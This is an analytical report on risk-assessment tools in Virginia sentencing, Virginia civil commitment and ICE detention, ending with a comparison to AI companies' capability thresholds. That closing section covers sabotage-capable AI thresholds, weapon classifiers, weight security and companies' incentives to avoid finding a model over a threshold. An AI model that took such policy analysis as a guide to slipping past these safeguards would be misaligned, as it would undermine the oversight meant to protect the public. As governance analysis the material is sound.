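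Judges' incentives probably matter too. Virginia's legislature reappoints trial judges every eight years, and since 2009 their evaluations have formally included how often they comply with the guidelines. Because a prison sentence within the usual range counts as compliance even for someone with a low risk score, diverting that person wouldn't improve a judge's record. Legislators could change this by requiring a written reason for refusing to divert, but most judges surveyed in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (Monahan, Metz and Garrett, 2018) opposed the idea.

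Prosecutors and defence lawyers also influence sentences. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of these the two sides had already negotiated the sentence. Officers were less likely to fill in the risk sheet in those cases. Prosecutors may therefore be the ones ignoring the score in some cases where judges appear to be.

The commission revised the sheet again in 2013 and removed the questions about work and marriage. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration or sentence length. A new formula had similarly made little difference in Kentucky.

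### Longer sentences for sex offenders

In 1999 legislators asked the commission for a second instrument, this time to identify the sex offenders most likely to offend again. It came into use on 1 July 2001, for people convicted of rape or other sexual assaults. (Virginia uses a different instrument when it decides whether to confine someone after the prison sentence ends.)

The commission studied about 600 people convicted of sex felonies and followed them for five to ten years. The resulting sheet assigns points for the offender's age, schooling, work, arrest record and relationship to the victim, and for where the crime took place. Higher scores raise the top of the recommended range. The table's example is an offender whose ordinary range is 7 to 15 years.

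| Score | Change to the top of the range | Range in the example | Rearrested in the commission's sample | Share of rape offenders, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 or less | None | 7 to 15 years | 8% to 17% | 58% |
| 28 to 33 | +50% | 7 to 22.5 years | 41% | 20% |
| 34 to 43 | +100% | 7 to 30 years | 71% | 18% |
| 44 or more | +300% | 7 to 60 years | 100% | 3% |

The rearrest column covers new sex offences and other crimes against a person. The 100 percent figure calls for caution because it describes the same people the commission studied to build the instrument, and because the top group was probably very small. In the 2006 fiscal year, that group contained seven people convicted of rape.

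A low score didn't lower anyone's range. On paper, the instrument could only make sentences longer, or leave them as they were.

In *Christopher Drew Brooks v. Commonwealth* (Judge Bumgardner, 2004), a statutory rape case, the ordinary worksheets recommended a sentence of 7 to 16 months. Brooks's risk score raised the upper limit to 24 months, and the trial judge imposed 18. Without the score, the sentence would have been two months above the range, and the judge would have had to explain it. Brooks appealed, calling the adjustment unfair, but the Court of Appeals of Virginia upheld the sentence because the guidelines are advisory and the law allowed up to ten years.

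Judges usually did not use the extended part of the sentencing range. The commission's figures for 2006 imply that they sentenced about 25 of the 89 higher-scoring rape offenders within it.

### Why did sentences for rape fall?

At the first cutoff, the sex offender instrument seemed to work as intended. Stevenson and Doleac found that people who scored just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer. But this is also a comparison between two groups, and judges could have created the difference by becoming more lenient with the lower scorers.

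Stevenson and Doleac compared people convicted of rape with people convicted of other crimes, before and after July 2001. They found that the incarceration rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentence length by about 24 percent. The two groups showed no sign of different trends beforehand, and the number of rape cases did not change when Virginia introduced the instrument.

The 24 percent figure comes from the formula that gives great weight to sentences of zero. The median term for incarcerated sex offenders was 32 months. If five in every 100 defendants had gone from 32 months to zero, the formula would give a fall of about 21 percent, even if no other sentence changed. Average time served would fall by much less. So the finding may mostly reflect a few people who avoided prison, and it doesn't show that the typical prison term for rape became a quarter shorter.

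For sexual assault, by contrast, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that both incarceration and sentence length rose. They attribute the difference to the bottom of the recommended range. For rape, the instrument raised only the top of the range, so a judge could still give a short sentence without departing from the guidelines. For sexual assault, the commission also used the score to calculate the ordinary recommended sentence, which raised the minimum. A judge who wanted to be lenient now had to depart from the guidelines and explain why.

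This explains why judges could be lenient in rape cases, but not why they became more lenient than before. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects judges politically. If someone who got a short sentence commits another rape, the judge can deflect some of the blame by pointing to the low score as a second opinion. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. As an example of the political risk of leniency, they cite Aaron Persky, a California judge who gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault in 2016 and lost his job in a recall vote.

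A high score should make leniency harder for a judge to defend, so whether a tool makes sentencing harsher or more lenient overall depends partly on how many people score on each side of the cutoff. About 58 percent of rape offenders had low scores in 2006, but only 36 percent of scored nonviolent offenders were recommended for diversion in 2003. This might help explain why sentences fell for rape while incarceration for nonviolent crimes stayed flat, although Stevenson and Doleac don't test it.

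### Evidence for the shield

Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt safer being lenient when a low score supported them. This is direct evidence about motive, but it comes from judges who agreed to be interviewed, and it doesn't show how much their sentences changed. Albright found that Kentucky judges became more lenient when they could place some of the blame on a recommendation, which supports the same mechanism. But Kentucky's law explicitly recommended release, whereas Virginia's sex offender instrument never recommended a shorter sentence.

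Stevenson and Doleac also argue against the main alternative explanation, that judges learned from the form that rape offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The form ranks people but gives no probability of reoffending, so in their view it could hardly have changed judges' beliefs about the average offender. This argument is not decisive, because the form's three boxes are for people whose characteristics match "a significant risk of recidivism" among other sex offenders. A judge who saw case after case with all three boxes empty could reasonably conclude that most of these defendants posed no significant risk.

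Plea bargaining is another possible explanation. A defendant whose sentencing range now extends to 30 or 60 years has a strong reason to accept a deal, and some deals may have led to shorter sentences than a trial would have. Stevenson and Doleac lacked good data on how many cases ended in agreed sentences, so they can't rule this out.

The commission's 2006 figures provide little support for the shield hypothesis. Judges sentenced 18 percent of low-scoring rape offenders below the range, and about 16 percent of higher scorers. If low scores gave judges cover, one might expect a larger difference. However, the number of cases is small, and judges could have been lenient by choosing the bottom of the range, which these figures don't measure.

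Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using the files of people sentenced before July 2001 to calculate the scores they would have received. Sentences should have fallen for low scorers if the shield hypothesis is right, and mainly for high scorers, who faced the longer ranges, if plea bargaining was responsible. Stevenson and Doleac couldn't check this because the state's data lacked earlier defendants' scores and some of the facts needed to calculate them.

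That test would not show whether low scores give judges cover or information, since either would make judges more lenient towards low scorers. The timing of reappointment might, because a judge whose eight-year term is about to end has more to fear from a scandal than one who has just been reappointed. If low scores work by giving judges cover, they should reduce sentences most in the last year or two of a term, but if they work by informing judges, the timing shouldn't matter.

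In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, 340 judges each sentenced a hypothetical defendant, and the researchers randomly varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the better-off defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Voters and legislators won't blame a judge for releasing a hypothetical defendant, so the leniency can't have come from political cover. At least some of the effect of a risk score must come from how judges think about the defendant.

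## Virginia civil commitment: an instrument and cutoff written into law

Virginia scores many sex offenders again near the end of their prison terms, using a different instrument from the one its judges see at sentencing, and this second score helps decide whether they go free. Civil commitment of sexually violent predators means holding people in a secure treatment facility after their sentences end, because a court expects them to commit more sexual violence. Twenty states had such programmes in 2011, according to *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012), an audit by the Virginia legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The US Supreme Court upheld Kansas's programme in 1997 by five votes to four. It reasoned that the confinement was not punishment if its main purpose was treatment and people could leave once they were no longer dangerous.

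Virginia was the only one of the 20 states whose law named both a specific instrument and a cutoff. That made the rule hard to change when the instrument's developers revised their estimates of risk.

### From score to court order

Under the law JLARC examined, the process began ten months before release for prisoners serving time for any of a list of sexual crimes. A prison psychologist filled in the Static-99 from the prisoner's file, without an interview. The Static-99 has ten questions, including ones about age, earlier sex offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Scores run from 0 to 12. Prisoners who scored 5 or more went on to the next stage, as did those who scored 4 and had committed certain crimes against young children. Everyone else went free at the end of their sentence.

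A psychologist under contract to the state then interviewed the prisoner and looked for a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made predatory behaviour hard to control. A committee of seven officials voted on a recommendation, and the attorney general's office decided whether to ask a court for commitment. At trial, the state had to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. If the state won, the judge chose between commitment and conditional release, which meant living in the community with treatment and GPS monitoring. Courts reviewed each commitment every year for five years and every two years after that.

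Between 2003 and 2010, 4,034 people with qualifying convictions left prison, and 703 of them met the cutoff. The attorney general's office took about 60 percent of those 703 to court. JLARC estimated that 303 would be committed, and courts placed another 55 directly on conditional release.

Officials could drop a high scorer's case at any later stage, but they could not pursue a low scorer's case. By contrast, judges in Kentucky and sentencing judges in Virginia could override a score in either direction.

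### The 2006 changes

Virginia had screened prisoners with an instrument called the RRASOR, and only four crimes made a prisoner eligible for commitment. In 2005 the Virginia State Crime Commission recommended switching to the Static-99 with a cutoff of 4 and adding to the list of crimes. The legislature adopted the Static-99 in 2006, chose the higher cutoff of 5 for most prisoners, and expanded the list to 28 crimes. Legislators had an official estimate that commitments and costs would rise. JLARC concluded from the bills and studies of the time that the aim was to make more people eligible.

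Under the RRASOR, 5 to 7 percent of those screened had met the cutoff each year, compared with 22 to 26 percent under the Static-99. The number of people eligible for commitment rose by 450 percent.

JLARC attributes that increase to the new instrument, but the instrument probably explains not quite all of it. A 450 percent increase means five and a half times as many people, while the share meeting the cutoff grew three- to fivefold. Some of the rest came from screening more people. When the longer list took effect, the number of prisoners with a qualifying conviction rose from 2,833 to 3,406, and the number released in a year rose from 464 to 575.

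Still, the longer list explains only a small part of the growth. From 2007 to 2010, between 8 and 17 percent of the people whom courts found to be predators each year had qualifying convictions only for the newly added crimes. JLARC couldn't make the same comparison at the screening stage because it had no reliable data on the crimes of the people screened. The list may have mattered more at that stage, since some of the added crimes seldom led to commitment. For example, one covered sex between an 18-year-old and a consenting 14-year-old, and the attorney general's lawyers were reluctant to pursue such cases.

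The cutoff probably mattered more than the choice of instrument. JLARC's audit gives the scores of 3,140 people screened with the Static-99. If the legislature had accepted the Crime Commission's cutoff of 4 for everyone, 34 percent of them would have gone on to the next stage. With a cutoff of 7, only 5 percent would have, about the same as under the RRASOR, so Virginia could have adopted the Static-99 without making more people eligible.

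### More commitments and higher costs

Admissions to the state's commitment facility rose from 24 in 2005 to 67 in 2008. The Virginia Secretary of Health and Human Resources (2012) attributed this rise to the new instrument and the longer list together.

The psychologists also judged a larger share of the people they evaluated to be predators, up from 34 percent between 2003 and 2005 to 79 percent in 2007 and 2008. A looser screen should have lowered that share by sending them more people who pose little risk. Perhaps an official high score made the psychologists more willing to call someone a predator, which would be a legitimation effect. The office running the programme attributed the rise to the psychologists' growing experience. By 2010 the share had fallen to 53 percent with the same instrument and cutoff, so the score can't be the whole explanation. Individual psychologists' rates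 ranged from 28 to 75 percent, and JLARC found no difference in their cases that explained the gap.

In 2009 the facility took in 63 people, while six left or died. When so few leave, the number held keeps growing even if admissions stop rising. The facility cost $62 million to build and had 300 beds. By August 2011 it held about 270 people, and the state was preparing to put two people in rooms designed for one.

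The facility's annual budget grew from $5.8 million in 2005 to about $24 million in 2011. The Washington Times (2011) reported that this came to $91,000 per resident, compared with roughly $24,000 for a prison inmate. Only a tenth of the money went to treatment. JLARC calculated that a man committed at 30 who never progressed in treatment would cost the state about $4.3 million over his lifetime, including his time in prison.

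### A score of 5 comes to mean less

When Virginia adopted the Static-99, its developers estimated that 32 percent of people who scored 5 would reoffend within five years. They later collected more data and lowered their estimates. In 2009 they issued a revised instrument, the Static-99R, which gives older people lower scores.

| Score | Original estimate | Updated estimate, October 2008 | Static-99R, November 2009 |
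|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 32% | 17% | 11% |
| 6 | 39% | 22% | 15% |
| 7 | – | 28% | 19% |
| 8 | – | 35% | 24% |
| 9 | – | 43% | 30% |

One developer told JLARC that the original high estimates were "a fluke in the data". Legislators had chosen a cutoff that seemed to mean a one-in-three chance of reoffending, but the chance was closer to one in six, or one in nine on the revised instrument. These figures leave out crimes that never led to a conviction, so the true rates are higher. Because the law specified a score rather than a probability, the cutoff stayed at 5 when the estimated risk fell.

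JLARC counted 275 people whom the state had sent for evaluation after it could reasonably have adopted the newer versions of the instrument. Of these, 224 (81 percent) would not have met a comparable cutoff. Courts had already committed 30 of the 224, and JLARC expected them to commit about 25 more.

These numbers depend on which score on the newer versions is treated as equivalent to the original 5. JLARC used 7, which fits if the aim is to select people who are unusually risky compared with other sex offenders. Under the original estimates, someone who scored 5 was 3.7 times as likely to reoffend as someone with a typical score of 2, and a 7 on the newer versions means about the same. If the aim is instead to select people with a one-in-three chance of reoffending, the equivalent score is 8 or 9, and even more of the 275 would have fallen short. But the developers also publish higher estimates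 for groups that resemble their high-risk samples, in which a 6 on the Static-99R means a 31 percent chance of reoffending. If Virginia's prisoners were like those groups, JLARC's count of people who fell short is too high.

The count also doesn't show that the 30 people were wrongly committed, since each had an interview and a court hearing. The psychologists judged nearly half of the 224 to be predators, and a mental disorder that the Static-99 doesn't measure could explain some of those judgements. But the psychologists knew everyone they saw had met the cutoff, so their opinions weren't fully independent of it.

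State officials could perhaps have switched to the Static-99R sooner. The law also allowed "a similar score on a comparable, scientifically validated instrument", which JLARC thought permitted the change. Officials at all three agencies involved disagreed, and argued that researchers had not yet tested the Static-99R enough. The developers had given mixed advice about when to switch, although one of them, Karl Hanson, told JLARC that hardly any credible expert would still defend the original Static-99.

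### People the cutoff let through

The fixed cutoff also produced the opposite error. A man imprisoned for a sexual crime against a child told a prison counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he could not control himself if released. The counsellor warned the screening staff, but the man scored 3 because the Static-99 has no question about a person's intentions. The state had to release him without further review.

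The instrument could also underrate serial offenders. One man had attacked college students in Charlottesville over ten years, but the courts convicted and sentenced him for all the attacks together, which the Static-99 counts as a single occasion. Staff estimated that he would score below 5. He was serving four life sentences, so the state was unlikely to have to decide whether to commit him.

An official estimated that the cutoff missed three to five dangerous people a year. JLARC recommended removing the instrument and the score from the law so that the agencies could choose a current instrument and depart from its cutoff when they had good reason.

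### The 2012 law

The legislature acted on only part of this advice. A 2012 law, in force from January 2013, kept the Static-99 and the cutoff of 5. It let the director of the prison system refer people who scored below the cutoff if their records showed "aggravating circumstances". The director could exclude high scorers only if a permanent medical condition or terminal illness left them harmless.

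The law now allowed low scorers to enter the process for many reasons but high scorers to leave it at this stage for only one. Yet JLARC had found that newer evidence would have screened out 224 people over about two years, while the cutoff missed only a handful a year. Legislators may have feared blame for a mistaken release more than for a needless commitment, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did.

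The 2012 law also told the agencies to design a better screening procedure. The Virginia Department of Corrections (2012) describes a small test of two options. Staff reviewed a sample of people who had scored 4 or more and completed their screening in 2009, without knowing what had happened to them. Under the existing rule, 43 of these people had been referred for evaluation, and courts had found 20 of them to be predators. Under the option the department preferred, which let staff override the score in either direction, staff referred 27 people, including 17 of the 20.

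Staff using the new options would also have referred six or seven of the 18 people in the sample who had been released under the existing rule, so part of the benefit might have disappeared in practice. The test measured whether staff agreed with the courts, not whether the people they did not refer reoffended.

### Fewer referrals after 2018

The legislature removed the Static-99 from the law in 2018. According to VPAP (2018), a website that tracks Virginia politics, the prison system now uses an "evidence-based assessment protocol" that its director and the state's behavioural health commissioner approve. From July 2018, almost ten years after the developers first lowered their risk estimates, staff used the Static-99R together with individual factors that raise or lower risk.

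The share of people referred for evaluation then fell sharply. The figures below come from annual reports by the Virginia Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services (2024 for 2018 and 2019, 2025 for later years).

| Year of release | Screened | Referred | Share referred | Found to be predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 495 | 80 | 16.2% | 49 |
| 2019 | 465 | 35 | 7.5% | 24 |
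| 2020 | 454 | 34 | 7.5% | 21 |
| 2021 | 464 | 49 | 10.6% | 34 |
| 2022 | 453 | 31 | 6.8% | 22 |
| 2023 | 444 | 37 | 8.3% | 26 |
| 2024 | 411 | 27 | 6.6% | 17 |
| 2025 | 418 | 32 | 7.7% | 23 |

The last column includes estimates for 2024 and 2025, because some cases were still in court.

The share referred is now only slightly higher than under the RRASOR. In 2012 the state was screening about 615 people a year and referring 22 percent of them, or roughly 135. In 2025 it referred 32. The pool had shrunk by a third, but at the 2012 rate the state would still have referred about 92 people, so most of the fall came from the lower share referred.

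Virginia changed the instrument, the cutoff and the staff's discretion at about the same time, so these figures can't separate their effects. They do show that letting staff override the score doesn't necessarily increase detention, even though the 2012 law had widened discretion mainly in favor of detention.

The Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services says the new procedure identifies high-risk offenders more accurately, because courts now find a larger share of those referred to be predators. The share rose from 61 percent for 2018 to an average of 68 percent since. But any stricter screen that ranks people reasonably well would raise this share, even if it missed a greater number of dangerous people. The department would have to count new offences among the people it decides not to refer to find out whether the new procedure misses more of them.

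The new procedure applies only to people still in prison. People committed under the old cutoff stay in the facility until a court agrees to release them.

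## US immigration detention: a tool that stopped recommending release

Virginia's legislature wrote a risk assessment tool and its cutoff into law, and was slow to change them when the evidence changed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and detains people for deportation, by contrast owned its tool, kept the scoring rules secret and could change them at any time. In June 2017 ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and releases fell by about half.

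Immigration detention is civil, so it is not legally a punishment. Its accepted purposes are to ensure that people attend deportation proceedings and to protect the public. Congress has made detention mandatory for some groups, such as people with certain convictions. For everyone else, an ICE officer can order release, set a bond of at least $1,500, or detain the person without bond. Detainees can ask an immigration judge to reconsider at a bond hearing, but ICE's decision often stands. Many detainees have no lawyer and never ask for a hearing, and *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that judges had refused bond in about 54 percent of these hearings since 2001.

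### How the tool worked

ICE began testing the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment* (Noferi and Koulish, 2015) calls it the largest pre-hearing risk assessment experiment in US history, potentially affecting over 400,000 people a year. ICE had adapted it from criminal justice reforms that had reduced pretrial detention. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), the tool was meant to curb detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. Officials also promised that it would make decisions more consistent and screen out people whom detention would especially harm. The United Nations refugee agency reviewed an early version and warned that the method seemed heavily weighted towards detention.

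An officer ran the RCA while booking someone into custody. The officer first recorded any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child, and the software checked whether the law required detention. The software then added up points separately for danger to the public, mostly from criminal databases, and for flight risk, mostly from an interview. It rated each total low, medium or high.

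Under the first set of rules, 4 points or fewer meant a low risk to public safety, 5 to 11 meant medium, and 12 or more meant high. An arrest for drunk driving added 7 points even without a conviction, enough by itself to make someone a medium risk. In the flight score, living with close family took off one point, having a US citizen spouse or child took off two, and having no stable address added two.

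The software combined the two ratings into one of four recommendations: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine". The officer had to agree or explain why not. A supervisor then made the final decision.

### Rewriting the rules to reduce overrides

Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through public records requests and a lawsuit. They also asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights, and ICE produced none. Developers of risk instruments usually derive the points from records of who had fled or offended, but there is no sign that anyone did so here.

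From the start, ICE told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with their local office's policy on detention and bond. It then changed the scores and cutoffs to reduce the number of overrides. This moved the recommendation towards what supervisors were already doing, whereas in Kentucky the recommendation stayed the same and judges drifted away from it. An agency that adjusts a tool to match its staff's decisions can raise their rate of agreement with it without making its predictions more accurate.

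The released records contain 19 versions of the tool, including some from the pilot. Evans and Koulish found that the major changes, in January 2014 and February 2015, made it harsher. It began to rate people a medium danger for characteristics that had previously made them a low one. Two medium ratings had originally sent a case to the supervisor, but later produced a recommendation to detain without bond. In February 2015 ICE also replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with date of entry, which matched the Obama administration's policy of concentrating on recent arrivals. ICE released no evidence that it made this change because recent arrivals are more likely to abscond than people with homes and families in the country, though they may well be.

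The tool also protected vulnerable people less than officials had promised. ICE detained 63 percent of people with a special vulnerability whom the law did not require it to hold.

ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015, according to data The Intercept described. An ICE spokesman contradicted this in 2018, saying in a statement reprinted by the ABA Journal that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. But ICE later signed a court settlement that listed the tool's possible recommendations, and bond was not among them.

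None of this establishes whether adopting the RCA in 2013 raised or lowered detention, because the scoring rules record only what the software recommended.

### The edit of June 2017

Early in 2017 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their deportation cases continued. On 5 June ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. It also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement from lawyers suing ICE, the change also classed longstanding residents as high risks.

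Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025) compared decisions just before the edit with those just after it, as researchers had done for Travis County's overnight change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

In every 1,000 decisions, about 50 people were detained who would otherwise have been released. Detentions rose only about 6 percent, from roughly 900 to 950, because ICE was already detaining nearly everyone. The same change to the tool could have increased detentions far more at an agency that released half the people it arrested.

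After the edit, the tool made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule an officer who ordered a release. ICE's officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where the same is true of judges. Virginia's judges, for example, rejected 27 percent of recommendations against diversion.

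This is better evidence about recommendations than a study of a court adopting its first instrument, because courts usually change other things at the same time. ICE's staff had been using the RCA for more than four years, and the edit changed its recommendations from one day to the next. The executive order can't easily explain a sudden drop in June, because it was in force both before and after the edit.

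The estimate still measures more than the effect of removing the "release" recommendation. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of the changes to the flight-risk scores. The cut in referrals may also have mattered, because a supervisor who received an undecided case could release someone without overriding a recommendation. If managers told officers to be stricter that same week, the comparison would count the effect of those instructions as an effect of the software.

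A comparison around a single date also leaves out gradual changes, such as the rise in ICE's arrests. In the New York area, ICE was also arresting more people without criminal convictions, and lawyers there argued that the share released should therefore have risen. Hausman's data didn't include race or nationality, so the study can't show whether the edit affected some groups more than others.

### Legitimation or a command?

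Hausman describes the edit as a policy decision that ICE carried out by changing its software. There is a good case for this reading, because the president had already said what he wanted and an ICE officer, unlike a judge, needed a supervisor's approval for any release.

Before the edit, though, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them, so simple obedience doesn't explain their behavior. They seem to have preferred detention already, perhaps because they would be blamed for a bad release. Albright found that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation supported leniency. This suggests that removing the recommendation to release may have been enough to make ICE officers detain more people, even without a new reason to detain them.

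ICE withheld the risk score from most of the people it might have persuaded that detention was justified. Detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's decisions did not receive it. Detainees got a form stating only that ICE had decided to hold them. A lawyer for the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that the tool's main function seemed to be to provide "a veneer of objectivity and fairness". It may have done that for Congress, where ICE's director had promoted it, or for supervisors who saw a "high risk" rating without knowing what had produced it, but nobody has tested either possibility.

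The evidence therefore better supports the explanation that the software conveyed an order to stop releasing people than the explanation that it made detention seem legitimate. Changing the software probably had an advantage over issuing a written order because few people would notice the change. Reuters reported the missing release option only in 2018. A memo telling officers to stop releasing people would also have been much easier to challenge in court, since the law required them to consider each case individually.

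### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE in February 2020, alleging that its New York City office had been following a secret "no-release policy" since 2017. Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of an early ruling, says that an analysis by Hausman supported their claim. Hausman found that the office released 30 to 40 percent of people in 2013 and 2014, but 1 or 2 percent in 2018 and 2019.

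The release rate fell just as steeply among people ICE rated low risk. The office released about 47 percent of them between 2013 and June 2017 and 4 percent over the next two years, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The Intercept reported that the tool recommended detention for 53 percent of low-risk people and later for 97 percent. In each period, the release and detention figures add up to about 100 percent, so the two accounts may be describing the same statistic. According to the lawsuit, immigration judges later released about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained.

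ICE used the same software across the country, but releases in New York fell much further than the national drop that Hausman measured in June 2017. Part of the difference arises because the New York figures compare whole years, so they include the effects of other changes over that time. The rest suggests that the New York office had its own policy, which the edited tool supported but did not create.

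In March 2020 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, ordered the office to decide each case individually. The plaintiffs later told the court that ICE had kept using the tool. The two sides settled in March 2022, with ICE denying ever having had a no-release policy.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) required the office to decide each case within 48 hours, complete a worksheet and consider whether the person could afford a bond, but it did not guarantee anyone's release. ICE kept the tool and the right to change it, but had to warn its New York officers that the tool could recommend only detention or a supervisor's decision, and tell them that release and bond "are always available on a case-by-case basis".

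Releases did not rise after this warning, which suggests that the tool's missing option was not the main thing holding officers back. From June 2017 to September 2019, before the settlement, the office released fewer than 2 percent of people and set a bond for fewer than 0.1 percent. From March 2022 to February 2025, it released 0.8 percent and set a bond for another 0.4 percent, according to figures from Hellerstein reported by the news site City Limits. In a later motion, the lawyers counted one release and no bonds from January 2024 to February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025).

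Orders from the Trump White House can't explain those figures either, because Joe Biden was president for nearly all of the period after the settlement. ICE may have been arresting people with more serious records in those years. But the most likely explanation is that detention had become routine at the office, and a worksheet and a warning were not enough to change that.

In August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order extends the court's monitoring by a day for every day ICE fails to comply.

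### Does the tool still matter?

By then ICE had adopted a policy that made the tool irrelevant for many of the people it arrested. Under long-standing practice, people who had entered the country without inspection and were living there could ask for bond (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 8 July 2025 ICE issued guidance that treated them like people stopped at the border, for whom detention is mandatory. Under the guidance, ICE would stop issuing them the form that records a custody decision. They could leave detention only through parole, which the government grants at its discretion, and immigration judges could not give them bond hearings.

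Officers have no discretion over whether to detain these people, so a risk score cannot inform the decision. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described a group of them, many with children who are US citizens, whom the government had detained without determining whether they were dangerous or likely to flee. Congress also narrowed ICE's discretion in 2025 by passing the Laken Riley Act, which requires detention for immigrants accused of certain crimes, including shoplifting.

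The RCA could still influence decisions about people who entered legally, such as those who overstayed a visa, because the memo left most of them eligible for release. But the total number of people detained now depends mainly on arrests and on how the government reads the law. In July 2025, before the new guidance could have had much effect, ICE was holding more than 57,000 people, a record according to Detention Watch Network's *New ICE policy puts millions at risk of indefinite detention*.

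The courts may restore some of the officers' discretion. Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) reports that nine federal appeals courts have rejected the government's interpretation and two have accepted it. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered the country in 2005 and later received a work permit. ICE arrested him in September 2025. His lawyers say he has never faced a criminal charge, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). A lower court gave him a bond hearing, and a judge found him eligible for release.

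If the government loses, ICE officers will again have to decide whether to release people like da Cunha while their cases continue. The RCA could then inform those decisions, but it still can't recommend release unless ICE has changed it since the 2022 settlement.

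## Capability thresholds at AI companies and the timing of releases

ICE wrote the scoring rules for its own tool and could change them without asking anyone. AI companies have similar control over their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to take precautions. Unlike ICE, they also earn money from releasing models. Anthropic published the first version of its threshold policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

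### From defendants to models

An AI company scores a model instead of a person. Withholding the model corresponds to detention, and deploying it, whether inside the company, to selected customers or to the public, corresponds to release. Filters that block questions about weapons resemble the curfews and reporting rules that courts attach to release.

The equation for the number of people detained, D = N[qa + (1 − q)b], can also give the number of models a company withholds. N becomes the number of models the company has ready, q the share it judges to be over a threshold, and a and b the shares it withholds above and below that threshold. If the company releases every model above the threshold with extra safeguards, a is zero, and even a very low threshold keeps no model from being released. But companies finish only a few major models a year, so the length of a delay matters more than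 the number of models withheld.

The comparison has limits because court staff who score defendants gain nothing from a low score, whereas a company that wants to release a model usually designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. The company can also change the threshold.

AI companies also face different incentives from judges. Judges lean towards jail because only their mistaken releases become known. An AI company that holds back a model immediately loses sales, because customers can buy a rival's. The harm from a mistaken release may come much later, and investigators may never trace it to one model. These incentives should make companies reluctant to find that a model has crossed a threshold.

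Researchers check a risk score by looking up who later offended. Nobody can check a capability threshold this way, because there is no record of which models contributed to a catastrophe and which did not. Without one, nobody can calculate an AUC or find out whether "high risk" means a 4 percent chance or 40 percent.

A company can change a model after scoring it, while a defendant's age and record stay the same. This is an advantage because good safeguards reduce the danger itself, but it means the company can seldom use the score alone to decide whether to release the model.

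### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. A third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and a fourth covers automated AI research.

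Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which test results would count as crossing a capability threshold. Its staff test the models and write a risk report every three to six months, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

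Anthropic defines the AI-research threshold most exactly. The threshold is met if the company has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

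The policy gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company that achieved an 81-fold gain in one year would therefore have doubled its pace, but an 18-fold gain would fall well short.

Crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards instead of a ban. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 set. That set includes classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and payments to people who report ways around them. It also includes security controls for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

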